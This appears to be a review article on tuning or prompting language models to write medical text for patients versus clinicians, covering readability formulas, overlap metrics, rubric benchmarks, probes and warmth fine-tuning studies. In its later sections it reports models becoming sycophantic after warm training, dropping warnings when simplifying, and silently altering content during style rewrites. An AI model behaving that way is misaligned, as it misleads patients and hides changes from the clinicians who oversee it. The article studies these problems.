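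The standard training objective has no term for fidelity, and Magical adds one. It uses contrastive training, which pulls matching items together and pushes others apart. After A has processed an expert text, the researchers compare the result with what A produces for the text's own lay version and for the lay versions of other texts. The extra term, which training makes as small as possible, is in essence:

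L = −log [ exp(s₊/τ) / (exp(s₊/τ) + Σ exp(s₋/τ)) ]

Here s₊ is the similarity between the expert text and its own lay version, each s₋ is the similarity between the expert text and another text's lay version, and τ is a constant set to 0.5. If s₊ is 0.8 and there are two other lay versions, each with a similarity of 0.2, L is about 0.47. If training raises s₊ to 0.9, L falls to about 0.40. The researchers multiply L by 0.3 or 0.5, depending on the base model, and add it to the usual loss.

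They apply the term only in some of the model's layers, the successive stages that process a text. To choose these layers, they trained a simple classifier on each layer's activity to tell matching pairs of expert and lay texts from mismatched pairs, and kept the layers where the classifier performed best.

This is a weak test of fidelity for medical purposes because the wrong answers in the contrast are summaries of different papers. A lay version that drops a warning about kidney disease is still far closer to its own source than to a paper on fruit-fly genes, so the term hardly penalises the omission. A stricter version would contrast the correct lay text with a copy that had a condition deleted or "may" changed to "does". Removing the term from the 8-billion-parameter Llama model lowered overlap with human-written summaries by only about 0.6 points on average.

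In the results for larger models, the Qwen2.5 7B scores were probably copied by mistake from the Llama 3.1 8B scores, because the same twelve numbers appear again in a later table that covers only the Llama model. The table below gives the Llama model's ROUGE-1 scores, which measure how many single words a summary shares with a human-written one.

| Method | Numbers trained | Cochrane | eLife | PLOS Genetics |
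|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with one example | none | 41.67 | 35.82 | 39.13 |
| One adapter, rank 24 | 62 million | 41.32 | 48.25 | 41.98 |
| Three adapters, rank 8 | 62 million | 40.19 | 49.40 | 47.55 |
| Full fine-tuning | 8,030 million | 43.20 | 48.76 | 44.81 |
| Magical | 42 million | 45.71 | 50.44 | 48.77 |

Three small adapters did clearly better than one large adapter on PLOS Genetics, slightly better on eLife, and slightly worse on Cochrane. They won nine of the twelve comparisons across four overlap measures and three collections. Full fine-tuning, which has no limit on rank, beat the single adapter in ten of the twelve but never matched Magical. This counts against the idea that low rank is the main weakness of plain LoRA. Mixing styles in one adapter seems to do at least as much harm.

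It is harder to tell which part of Magical produces the improvement. Liao and colleagues present the repeated Llama scores as Magical with a single B matrix, but they are identical to those of plain LoRA, which also lacks the contrastive term. The drop from Magical to those scores therefore does not isolate the effect of the separate B matrices.

In the main tests, the researchers set the switch by hand, always choosing the B matrix trained on the collection the text came from. A real system would need some way to know which style a reader wants, and they did not build one. When they let the model choose and blend the B matrices itself, its choices were close to random and scores fell to about the level of a single adapter. Deliberately setting the switch wrong in 40% of cases lowered scores less, and Magical still scored above plain LoRA. But these are all lay styles, and sending a patient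 the professional version would be a much worse mistake than sending an eLife-style summary to someone who would have preferred Cochrane's.

One sample gives some support to the claim about fidelity. It concerns a review of blood sampling in newborns, which found that drawing blood from a vein hurt less than pricking the heel and that a sweet solution reduced the pain further. The plain LoRA model contradicted the review by writing that the solution does not reduce the pain of a heel prick. Magical got this right and explained both procedures. It left out that babies were much more likely to need a second puncture with the heel prick, but so did the human-written summary. Two experts in medical data analysis, rating 60 texts without knowing which model wrote them, gave Magical an average of 8.2 and plain LoRA 7.0, presumably out of 10. They gave one overall score, so the ratings do not separate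 fidelity from clarity.

NoteAid-Chatbot had supervised training on example answers, then reinforcement learning, in which the model received rewards for good results in conversations with a simulated patient. The quality of this training depends on how closely the simulated patient resembles real ones, who may well be confused by things that a language model can interpret correctly. MediClear more simply regenerates a text until it meets a target reading grade. This method can work with almost any model without training, but unless it also checks the content, it will accept a version that met the grade by dropping a warning.

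### What current models do with a prompt

The most direct evidence on prompting comes from ophthalmology. In *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*, Bulla, Lavinsky and colleagues (2026) took 400 questions from YouTube comments on eye-care videos and gave them to four models: GPT 5.2, Gemini 3, Claude Opus 4.5 and OSS-20b, a much smaller open-weight model from OpenAI. The goal was for each answer to match the reading level of its question on a three-level scale.

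Each model answered every question under four conditions. In the first, the prompt did not mention reading level. In the second, the model had to judge the question's reading level from its wording. In the third, it received a readability formula and had to estimate the score itself. In the fourth, a short program calculated the score, and the prompt specified which level to write at.

The program worked best for all four models. The table compares it with the condition that had no instruction on reading level. Agreement is measured by weighted kappa, where 1 means that questions and answers always had the same level and 0 means that they matched no more often than by chance.

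| Model | Agreement, no instruction | Agreement, program | Accuracy, no instruction | Accuracy, program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 0.25 | 0.90 | 100% | 99.75% |
| Gemini 3 | 0.22 | 0.94 | 98.75% | 98.25% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 0.69 | 97% | 95.75% |
| OSS-20b | 0.16 | 0.88 | 90% | 85.5% |

The models were much better at writing to a given level than at guessing which level to use. When they had to judge a question's level themselves, their estimates had almost no relation to the formula's, with agreement between −0.04 and 0.13. Their answers matched their own estimates fairly well, with agreement between 0.54 and 0.94. A developer can therefore get most of the benefit by stating the level in the prompt.

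Controlling the reading level had little effect on accuracy in the three stronger models, where no difference between conditions was statistically significant. OSS-20b did worst throughout. Its accuracy fell from 90% to 83.75% when it had to use the formula, the only significant drop within any model. Estimating a score, writing to it and keeping the medical content correct may have been too much for a small model.

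The accuracy figures do not reflect omissions, because an answer could leave out details and still count as accurate. Two language models compared each answer with a reference answer that one ophthalmologist had approved, and a third settled disagreements. Their verdicts matched the ophthalmologist's in 89.5% of a sample of 640 answers, compared with 83.8% for a trainee ophthalmologist, so the judging was reasonable for what it measured.

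With the program's instruction, however, a separate completeness score, from 1 to 3, fell from 2.91 to 2.80 for both GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3, from 2.95 to 2.90 for Claude and from 2.76 to 2.63 for OSS-20b. The drops are small, and the judges agreed less well with the ophthalmologist on this score, but all four models moved in the same direction. The score covers only whether the answer dealt with each question the user asked, so leaving out a warning that the user hadn't asked about would not lower it.

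Matching the answer's reading level to the question's may also be the wrong goal. Readability formulas treat long sentences as difficult, and people often type comments without full stops. On the formula Bulla and colleagues used, a 60-word question averaging 1.4 syllables per word scores 76 when written as five sentences, which puts it in the easiest level, but 27 when typed as one, which puts it in the hardest. A patient who leaves out punctuation could therefore get an answer suited to a specialist. Using a fixed plain level or asking users what they want would avoid this problem. The researchers acknowledge that the formula can be unstable on short or ungrammatical text and that they did not test whether anyone understood the answers better.

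Strong models do not write plainly by default, so they need some instruction. *Can "AI" be a Doctor?* (Barone, Di Serio and colleagues, 2026) compared model answers with human ones on 50 questions from MedQuAD, a collection drawn from the public websites of the US National Institutes of Health. The human answers averaged a reading grade of 11.5. With a basic prompt, GPT-5 wrote at grade 16.9 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 14.3. Two older models, Mixtral and Med-PaLM 2, did not differ significantly from the human answers. The paper describes the human answers as physician-written, but edited web pages are probably plainer than what a busy doctor would write. On a second set, made up of real replies from doctors on a consultation website, GPT-5 and Claude again wrote harder text than the doctors.

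The gap closed when Barone and colleagues asked GPT-5 for a more empathetic answer. Its average reading level on the MedQuAD questions dropped by almost seven grades, to 10.0. When GPT-5 rewrote the human answers instead, the text was at grade 10.3. Both are easier to read than the originals but still well above the 6th to 8th grade level that the Northwestern University team recommends. The empathy prompt was aimed at tone, and asking for a specific reading level would probably have lowered the grade further.

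### Prompting a strong model or tuning a small one

For answering patients' open questions, there is now a better case for prompting a strong model than for tuning a small one, mainly because of medical accuracy. Even with no instruction on style, OSS-20b got one answer in ten wrong, while GPT 5.2 got none wrong. Tuning for reading level might not fix these errors, since ProSwitch improved style far more than accuracy.

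Prompting also avoids the risk that a model will learn to leave out information because its training answers did, and it is easier to change. A tuned model tends to do well only in the style it learned. Liao and colleagues trained adapters on each of their three collections and tested them on a fourth. The adapters scored between 36.6 and 41.3 on ROUGE-1, compared with 37.9 for a prompt and 51.7 for an adapter trained on the fourth collection. A hospital that changed its house style might therefore need new examples and more training. Magical reduces the training needed, because developers can keep A and train only a new B. This approach scored 53.8 while training about half as many parameters.

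Small models cost less to run, but the savings are modest for many users. In the ophthalmology study, 400 answers cost $12.93 in the most expensive case, Gemini 3 with the formula, and $0.03 with OSS-20b. At those rates, a million answers would cost about $32,000 with Gemini 3 and $75 with OSS-20b. The difference matters to a national health service or a free app, but much less to a single clinic, which would probably spend more on preparing training data and maintaining a model than it saved. Bulla and colleagues ran OSS-20b through an online service, so its price doesn't show what buying and running local hardware would cost.

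Privacy is a stronger reason to run a small model locally. A hospital can keep patients' records on its own machines, while using a commercial model normally requires sending them to another company. Contracts can limit what that company does with the records, but some hospitals will not be able or willing to send them. These hospitals must choose between prompting a local model and tuning one. The evidence for tuning is better here, since the untuned Llama 3 mostly did not follow requests for a school grade and MedReadCtrl did. But OSS-20b reached an agreement of 0.88 from a prompt alone, which suggests that newer small models may not need tuning for this either.

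Another advantage of local models is that their weights stay the same until the owner changes them. A company can update or withdraw a commercial model, and a prompt that worked on the old version may not work on the new one. Even with fixed weights, a model can word the same answer differently each time. Bulla and colleagues did not test how much their results varied when a model answered the same question again.

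A small tuned model makes most sense for rewriting text that a clinician has already approved, such as discharge instructions. The input already contains the medical content, so the model needs less knowledge of its own, and a checker can compare the two versions. MedReadCtrl and Magical do something close to this. But MedReadCtrl's chest-pain error happened under these same conditions, so comparing the output with the original is necessary.

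None of these studies directly compares a tuned model with a current large model prompted for a specific reading level. Tran and colleagues compared their tuned model with GPT-4 and Claude 3, which are now old. Liao and colleagues used a newer model, OpenAI's o3-mini, which came within a point of Magical on ROUGE-1 for Cochrane summaries, 46.5 against 47.4. It was far behind on eLife, 38.2 against 50.5, but it was given only a general request for plain language and one example. A model prompted this way can write a good lay summary that shares few words with eLife's and so scores low. The ophthalmology study had strong models and explicit targets but no tuned model. A fair test would give a tuned small model and a current large one the same approved texts and the same target grade, and have clinicians who did not build either system check every condition and warning.

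## What automatic tests of style and correctness measure

Checking medical answers by hand is slow, so most studies score the bulk of them with programs. Some measure style, and others try to measure correctness. The style scores are almost useless for catching bad advice, and several of the correctness scores are less reliable than they look.

### Reading-grade formulas

The Flesch-Kincaid formula turns two averages into a US school grade:

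Reading grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

The Flesch-Kincaid grade level is calculated from sentence length and syllables per word, so it doesn't measure whether medical advice is correct. "Do not take ibuprofen with warfarin" has 6 words and 11 syllables, so it scores 0.39 × 6 + 11.8 × 11/6 − 15.59, or grade 8.4. "You can take ibuprofen with warfarin" has the same counts and gets the same grade, though a patient who followed it could bleed badly.

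The formula is only a rough guide even to difficulty. "Your stent may clot" scores below zero because all four words have one syllable, though many patients don't know what a stent is. "Take paracetamol instead" scores 17, a postgraduate level, because of one long word that most British patients know. Averaging over a whole page evens out much of this, but a short answer that names several drugs can still score far too high. Training a model to lower the grade could therefore teach it to write "a painkiller" instead of "paracetamol", which a patient could take to include ibuprofen. *Assessing Readability with LLMs* (Thieffry and Martinc, 2026) adds that such formulas don't measure how complex the grammar is, how well the sentences connect or how densely a text packs its ideas.

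Because the readability formula uses averages, a text can lose most of its content with little change in grade. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve the Readability of German Online Medical Texts* (Miftaroski, Zowalla and colleagues, 2026) tested four chatbots by asking them to simplify 60 health texts "without reducing the content". ChatGPT-3.5 cut the first text from 950 words to 242, but its grade on a German formula with a similar scale rose slightly, from 9.4 to 9.8. The paper also cites a study in which Google Bard reached a sixth-grade level by omitting "significant information".

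Language models can judge reading level, but they are not clearly better at it than formulas. In earlier work that Thieffry and Martinc cite, prompted models beat the best formula on only six of fourteen collections of texts. In Thieffry and Martinc's own tests, models did better when they reasoned before answering and saw one example of each level. Leaving the definitions of the levels out of the prompt cut one model's average rank correlation with the correct levels from 0.60 to 0.47. The test texts were schoolbooks, news and other educational material, so anyone who wants a model to grade patient leaflets would first have to test it on them.

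### Term counts and the gap between styles

A term count is the number of words in an answer that appear on a list of technical vocabulary. The correct statement "warfarin thins the blood" and the false statement "warfarin thickens the blood" therefore get the same count. A technical term also counts the same whether or not the answer explains it. *MEDLAYXPLAIN* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of expert and lay descriptions of medical images, instructs its rewriting model to keep each original term in brackets at first use, as in "swelling (edema)". This helps patients who will see the term again in their records, but it raises the count.

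A gap score like ProSwitch's can rise even when neither kind of answer improves. Suppose professional answers average 4 terms and lay answers average 1, for a gap of 3. If the professional answers increase to 8 terms without adding information, the gap rises to 7. If instead the lay answers drop to zero terms because they say "your medicine" instead of "warfarin", the gap rises to 4, and patients no longer know which drug the warning is about.

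The ProSwitch formula also ignores the sign of the difference. A model that wrote jargon for patients and plain text for clinicians would get the same gap as a model that followed the instructions, although Pro F1 would expose the mistake. Publishing the two averages separately, with a target for each, is better.

### Overlap with a reference text

Many studies of simplification compare a model's output with a reference text, usually one that a person wrote. ROUGE-1 compares single words:

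ROUGE-1 = 2 × (shared words) / (words in the output + words in the reference)

This is the F1 version, which balances the share of the output's words that are in the reference against the share of the reference's words that are in the output. BLEU also looks at word order. It takes the proportion of the output's one-word, two-word, three-word and four-word sequences that also occur in the reference, and combines the four proportions:

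BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP is a penalty for outputs shorter than the reference. With "Do not take ibuprofen with warfarin" as the reference, two possible outputs score as follows:

| Output | ROUGE-1 | BLEU | Reading grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| You can take ibuprofen with warfarin | 0.67 | 0.51 | 8.4 |
| Avoid ibuprofen if you are on warfarin | 0.31 | 0 | 9.1 |

The dangerous sentence scores better on all three measures. It shares four of its six words with the reference, while the safe sentence shares only the two drug names and no two-word sequence. The error is even harder to notice in a longer text. If an output copies a 100-word reference but drops one "not", its ROUGE-1 score is 0.995.

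SARI, a measure designed for text simplification, compares the output with both the original and a human-written reference, and averages three scores for the words the model added, kept and deleted. A model scores higher for deleting words that the human writer also deleted, so if the writer left out a warning, the model scores higher for leaving it out too. Human summaries do omit such things, as the one on newborn blood tests did.

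Researchers disagree about what word overlap with a reference text shows. Liao and colleagues treat a higher ROUGE score as a sign that a lay text has kept more of the essential content. Jang and colleagues object that ROUGE and BLEU penalise the changes of vocabulary that simplification requires. The objection is strongest when the reference is the expert text, since copying it word for word would then give a perfect score. With a lay reference, plain words can score well only if the human writer chose the same ones.

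Results with human raters mostly support the objection. On the medical reports that Tran and colleagues kept out of training, MedReadCtrl scored 29.7 on BLEU and GPT-4 scored 11.6. Experts' accuracy ratings for the same collection were much closer, averaging 4.34 and 4.08 out of 5, and were identical at grade 11. *Lessons from the TREC Plain Language Adaptation of Biomedical Abstracts (PLABA) track* (2025) reports a larger comparison, from a shared task in which teams rewrote biomedical abstracts in plain language. Word-overlap scores generally matched manual judgements of simplicity and accuracy poorly. SARI was among the worst, even though the organisers had worked hard to write several good reference versions.

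### Similarity of meaning

BERTScore did much better in that task. It uses a language model to turn each token into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context. It then finds the most similar reference token for each output token and averages these similarities to get the precision. Finding the most similar output token for each reference token gives the recall in the same way, and the final score combines the two. "Avoid" can therefore get partial credit for matching "do not take", which it would not get from ROUGE.

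Tests that represent words as numbers, such as BERTScore, are weak at telling opposites apart because words with opposite meanings often appear in the same contexts. "Increase your dose" and "reduce your dose" differ in one word, and the numbers for "increase" and "reduce" may be quite similar. Changing "may cause" to "causes" is also likely to lower the score very little. *MedTextWeaver* (2026), a study of rewriting radiology reports, notes that both ROUGE and BERTScore are biased when medical terms have similar meanings, and uses measures built for radiology instead.

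A metric that agrees well with human raters across a mixed group of systems can also mislead. *Toward Human-Centered Readability Evaluation* (2025) describes a comparison in which BERTScore's precision agreed best with human judgement overall, but much less well among high-quality outputs. It separated bad simplifications from decent ones, but current models rarely write bad ones. Developers now mostly need to tell a good lay answer from one that looks good but omits a condition.

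### Scoring against physicians' criteria

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) scores answers without a reference text. Physicians wrote criteria for each conversation, and a language model, GPT-4.1, checks which ones an answer meets. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) reports 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria in total. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each criterion has a statement and a number of points, which can be negative. The score is the points an answer earns divided by the total positive points.

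For the warfarin question, a set of criteria might look like this (the example is invented):

- The answer advises against taking ibuprofen with warfarin: 8 points.
- It explains the risk of bleeding: 5 points.
- It suggests asking a pharmacist about alternatives: 4 points.
- It uses words a layperson would understand: 3 points.
- It states that the combination is safe: −8 points.

An answer that meets everything except the pharmacist criterion scores 16/20, or 0.8. One that calls the combination safe but meets the second, third and fourth criteria scores 4/20, or 0.2. This is a big improvement on ROUGE, because dangerous advice lowers the score more than unusual wording does. But the weights matter a lot. The automatic evaluator in *MEDLAYXPLAIN* takes an unweighted average of five scores between 0 and 1, so a lay description that scores 0 for factual correctness could still get 0.8 overall.

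*Health-SCORE* (2026) lists HealthBench's seven themes, two of which are directly relevant to a model that switches between professional and lay answers. "Expertise-tailored communication" covers whether the answer suits the user's level of knowledge, and "responding under uncertainty" covers whether it expresses doubt when it should. The trade-press article *Evaluating AI Models for Healthcare with HealthBench* reports that the models of 2025 were stronger on the first theme than on the second, as one would expect if style is easier to learn than judgement about evidence.

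How much to trust the grader depends on how much physicians agree with each other. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 judgements and found that physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. They disagreed least about hedging (19.2%) and most about whether the model should have asked for more context (30.0%). GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other. Its macro F1, which gives equal weight to criteria that an answer meets and those it fails, was 0.709, where 1 is perfect agreement.

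Some of this disagreement may be avoidable. The odds of disagreement were more than twice as high when a question lacked context or was ambiguous as when it had no uncertainty. Real medical uncertainty made no difference. Test questions for a two-register model should therefore state who is asking and give the relevant history, though this would help only a little, since missing context explained about 3% of the variation.

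*ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark that also uses physicians' criteria, found a kind of disagreement that matters more for lay answers. Many of the hardest cases were plausible answers that did not explicitly state emergency thresholds, limits on medication or follow-up plans. Simplification tends to produce such answers. A physician can fill in the missing details from medical training and mark the criterion as met, but a patient cannot fill them in. The criteria for lay answers should therefore require these details to be stated explicitly.

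OpenAI now has a second benchmark, HealthBench Professional, which *InclusionMed* (2026) describes as a test on clinicians' professional queries. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that, at the benchmark's launch in April 2026, GPT-5.4 in the ChatGPT for Clinicians product scored 59.0, while doctors with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7. The doctors could have scored lower without giving worse advice, because long answers have more chances to meet criteria and doctors tend to write short ones. The experts who answered questions for *WHBench* (2026), a benchmark on women's health, averaged 94 words per answer, compared with 200 to 500 for a typical model.

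OpenAI corrects for length in its recent results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, deducts 2.99 points from a HealthBench score for every 500 characters above 2,000, and 1.47 points on HealthBench Professional. Shorter answers get a bonus at the same rate. The adjusted scores are:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 56.5 | 57.0 | 58.3 |
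| HealthBench Professional | 51.8 | 60.5 | 64.7 |

OpenAI believes the original HealthBench is close to a noise ceiling, the point at which disagreement among graders hides real differences between models. Older results fit this view. OpenAI's o3 scored 60% in 2025, while GPT-6 Astra scored 56.9 before the length adjustment, although the newer model is unlikely to know less medicine. Differences in answer length may explain part of the gap.

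The length adjustment could penalize good lay answers, which often need extra sentences to explain what a professional term would convey in one word. Above 2,000 characters, it deducts about 3 points from the HealthBench score for every 500 characters, so further explanation lowers the score unless it adds at least that many points. Comparisons of professional and lay answers should report scores both with and without the adjustment.

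The two benchmarks contain different questions, so neither can show whether a model gives clinicians and patients the same advice. A model could score 64.7 on one and 58.3 on the other whether its professional and lay answers always agree or often conflict.

Grading by a model adds its own errors. *EvidenceAgentBench* lists model judges' known biases towards longer answers, answers in a certain position and their own output. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, a study in global health, attributes the gap between human and model judges mainly to the humans' clinical knowledge of local conditions.

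### Reading a model's internal activity

A linear probe is a small classifier meant to detect wrong answers from a language model's internal activity, without a reference or written criteria. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, tested whether such probes still work when the register changes. They gave a model a question with a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was medically correct, and recorded the numbers in one of the model's layers before it replied. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1.

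The researchers took 500 questions from MedQA, a collection based on the US medical licensing exam, each with one right and one wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote every pair in four registers: textbook prose, a patient's wording, a clinical note and casual internet language. The researchers trained the probes on 400 questions in textbook prose and tested them on the other 100 in all four registers, using four open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They also tested the probes on two other sets of exam questions.

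The main measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Test material | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Textbook prose | 0.78 |
| Patient's wording | 0.73 |
| Casual language | 0.70 |
| Clinical note | 0.63 |
| MMLU-medical questions | 0.65 |
| MedMCQA questions | 0.56 |

The average drop across the three other registers was about 0.10, compared with 0.12 on MMLU-medical and 0.21 on MedMCQA. Performance fell more with clinicians' shorthand than with patients' language. On 84 questions written by members of the public, the probes worked moderately well for the two larger models, with an AUROC of about 0.69, but much less well for the two smaller ones.

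The figure of 0.10 is somewhat optimistic. Mishra and colleagues chose the best layer for each register from its results on the test questions, which a hospital could not do for incoming messages. When they chose the layer from textbook prose alone, the drop was 0.16.

The raw scores are also unreliable as probabilities. Calibration error measures the gap between the scores and how often the answers are right. If a probe gives a group of answers an average score of 0.9 but only 60% are right, the error for that group is 0.3. The error averaged 0.341 across all models and registers, while a common standard for good calibration is below 0.05. A standard correction reduced the average to 0.135.

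Probes systematically misclassified correct statements as false when they contained an explicit negation, which is a particular problem for medical warnings such as "do not take ibuprofen with warfarin". For the two larger models, reading the probability that the model assigned to "yes" worked about as well as the probe. These results come from exam questions and small models, so it is unclear how well probes would work on the long, partly correct answers of a current chatbot. For now, probes might help choose which answers a clinician checks first, but they cannot be used to approve an answer for a patient.

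When Mishra and colleagues asked a model to change the register of a wrong answer, it also corrected the medical error without saying so, until they added an example in which the rewrite preserved the mistake. A request to change only the style can therefore change the content too, and a model could alter a clinician's unusual but deliberate instruction in the same way.

Even with the example in place, it was hard to tell how often the rewrites stayed faithful. When two language models judged 300 rewritten wrong answers against the same threshold, GPT-5 Nano flagged 120 as unfaithful and Grok 4.3 flagged one. The choice of judge hardly affected the probe results, but a developer who used only one judge to clean a training set would get a very different set depending on which one they chose.

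### Tests for a two-register model

Developers should test the two registers separately before comparing them. Reading grade and term counts are enough to confirm that the style changed, if some readers from each audience also check the text. Scoring answers against physicians' criteria is the best of these methods for testing correctness, with heavy penalties for dangerous statements and a separate score for each register. *WHBench* has separate criteria for appropriate uncertainty and for referring the patient to further care, so a friendly style cannot mask a failure on either. *AcuityBench* (2026) offers a good way to test judgments of urgency. It has models assign a case one of four levels of urgency and also discuss it in conversation, which can reveal a model that picks "emergency" from a list but advises the patient to rest.

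The most important test is whether the professional and lay answers to a question give the same advice. Separate accuracy scores don't measure this. If a model gets 90% of its professional answers and 90% of its lay answers right, both answers could be right for anywhere from 80% to 90% of questions.

A paired-answer test asks the same question in both registers and compares the answers point by point. An invented pair about pain relief for a patient on warfarin might give these results:

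| Point | Professional answer | Lay answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main advice | Avoid ibuprofen | Don't take ibuprofen | Same |
| Alternative | Acetaminophen, with a dose limit | Take paracetamol | Limit missing |
| Certainty | High doses may increase bleeding risk | No mention | Warning missing |
| Urgency | Same-day assessment for black stools | Mention black stools at your next visit | Conflict |
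| Mechanism | Effect on platelets | No mention | Acceptable |

The professional and lay answers don't have to match on every point, since patients rarely need the mechanism. Before seeing any output, clinicians should decide which points must appear in both, because it is easy to excuse an omission in a fluent answer. *Improving Health Literacy through Lay Summarization of Radiological Reports* (2026) uses, among other automatic checks, FENICE, which splits a summary into single claims and verifies each one against the source. This catches invented claims but not missing ones, so a second check has to confirm that each essential point in the professional answer also appears in the lay one.

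A program could do most of this comparison, but it would itself need testing. Developers can take pairs of answers that clinicians have approved and plant errors in the lay versions, such as by deleting a "not", changing "may" to "does", removing a dose limit or turning "today" into "this week". The share of planted errors that the program misses is a rough estimate of the share of real errors it will miss.

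## Controlled tests of whether training a style changes accuracy

To find out whether learning a style makes a model less accurate, researchers have to train the same base model on answers that differ only in style and compare the results. The main experiment of this kind tested warmth rather than lay language. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, trained five models to sound warmer and found that they made more mistakes, including on medical questions. A later study added a different control and attributed most of the loss of accuracy to fine-tuning itself.

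### Five models trained to sound warmer

Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute started with 1,617 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared publicly, containing 3,667 model answers. GPT-4o rewrote every answer in a warmer style, under instructions to keep its exact meaning and factual accuracy. The researchers compared 50 of the rewrites with the originals.

They fine-tuned the four open-weight models, Llama 8B, Mistral-Small, Qwen 32B and Llama 70B, using LoRA with rank 8 and α = 16. For GPT-4o they used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, which adjusts all the weights. They then compared each original model with the version trained for two passes over the warm answers.

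The medical test used 500 licensing-exam questions from MedQA. The researchers reworded them as if a relative were asking, so "a 15-year-old boy" might become "my brother, a 15-year-old". The other tests covered general knowledge (TriviaQA), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and conspiracy theories (the disinformation part of MASK). The models answered in free text, and GPT-4o marked the answers.

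| Test | Rise in error rate after warm training |
|---|---|
| MedQA | 8.6 percentage points |
| TruthfulQA | 8.4 |
| Disinformation | 5.4 |
| TriviaQA | 4.9 |

On MedQA, this is about one extra wrong answer in every 12 questions. Across all the tests, the error rate rose by 7.43 percentage points after adjusting for differences between models and tasks.

The paper's abstract gives a much higher range, 10 to 30 points. An earlier version, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), gives results for each model. On plain questions, errors rose by 0.2 points for Llama 8B, 4.1 for GPT-4o, 4.8 for Llama 70B, 9.7 for Qwen 32B and 15.1 for Mistral-Small. Errors rose by close to 30 points only for Qwen, when the user was both sad and mistaken.

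Sadness widened the average gap. When the researchers added a sentence such as "I'm feeling down about everything lately", the warm models' error rate was 11.9 points higher than the originals'. Anger and happiness made no significant difference, and the gap narrowed to 5.24 points when the user expressed admiration for the model. Many people who consult a medical chatbot are upset, so the figure for sadness may be more relevant to them. In the 2025 figures, the gap under sadness more than doubled for Qwen and Llama 70B but fell from 4.1 points to 2.3 for GPT-4o.

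The researchers also tested sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken beliefs. They added such a belief to each question, for example by suggesting that London is the capital of France. This raised every model's error rate, and the warm models' rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. In the same analysis, the warm models' error rate was already 7.6 points higher when the user stated no belief, so their greater sycophancy accounts for only the remaining 3.4 points. In a medical chatbot, this sycophancy would affect patients who state a mistaken belief, such as that ibuprofen is safe to take with warfarin.

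### Other explanations for the errors

Warm models wrote shorter answers, averaging 734 characters compared with 877, and shorter answers were slightly more often wrong. Adjusting for length reduced the rise in errors only slightly, from 7.43 percentage points to 6.99.

The warm models scored about as well as the originals on multiple-choice general knowledge questions and school mathematics problems, except that Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. A developer who ran only these standard tests of general ability would have missed the problem in the other four models.

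Warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as before on AdvBench, a standard test of refusals, but two of the five declined far fewer medical questions. According to the 2025 version, the original Llama 70B declined to answer 633 of 14,000 MedQA prompts and the warm one only 50. For Llama 8B the number fell from 708 to 56. Ibrahim and colleagues left refusals out of the medical scores, so these two warm models may have lost points by attempting hard questions that the originals declined. This could explain less than 5 percentage points of the rise in their error rates, and none of the rise for the other three models, which showed no such drop in refusals. The program that counted refusals looked for set phrases such as "I cannot", so it may have missed refusals in friendlier words.

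As their most important control, Ibrahim and colleagues trained Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations with the answers rewritten in a "cold" style that was direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 13 points lower than the originals' to 3 points higher, depending on the model and condition. So for these models, fine-tuning on the conversations did little harm to accuracy when the answers were cold.

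Prompting an untuned model to be warm had a weaker and less consistent effect. With such a prompt, Qwen 32B's accuracy fell by 4 points on plain questions and by 9 when the user stated a wrong belief, but Llama 70B's rose by 4 points on plain questions.

A well-written prompt can get newer models to be warm without being so agreeable. *FIGS* (2026), a test of sycophancy in multi-turn conversations, tried a prompt that asked for proportionate warmth and told the model to hold its position under pressure. Sycophancy fell from 27.4% to 8.2% in GPT-6 Astra and from 64.4% to 24.9% in Gemini 3.8 Flash. A neutral, factual prompt reduced sycophancy further, but the models then failed much more often to acknowledge what the user was going through.

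### A control with no change of tone

A direct style may itself improve accuracy, so cold answers are not a neutral comparison. Llama 70B's error rate on plain questions fell by 7 points after cold training, and this improvement could hide some damage from the fine-tuning. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) added the missing control by training models on the original, unaltered answers.

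They collected 15,870 conversations from the same kind of source and fine-tuned three 8-billion-parameter models using LoRA at rank 16. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on MedQA and on Medical-o1, which consists of medical reasoning questions that the models answered in free text.

| Model | Test | Base model | Original answers | Warm answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | MedQA | 59 | 57 | 56 |
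| Llama 3.1 | Medical-o1 | 43 | 42 | 41 |
| Qwen3 | MedQA | 66 | 63 | 62 |
| Qwen3 | Medical-o1 | 49 | 37 | 35 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | MedQA | 68 | 58 | 59 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Medical-o1 | 47 | 37 | 37 |

Two of the models lost 10 or more points on at least one test, and nearly all of the loss occurred without any change of tone. With warm answers, scores fell at most 2 points further, which could be chance on 500 to 700 questions. Shi and colleagues suggest that casual multi-turn conversations are so unlike exam questions that a model trained on them gets worse at exams.

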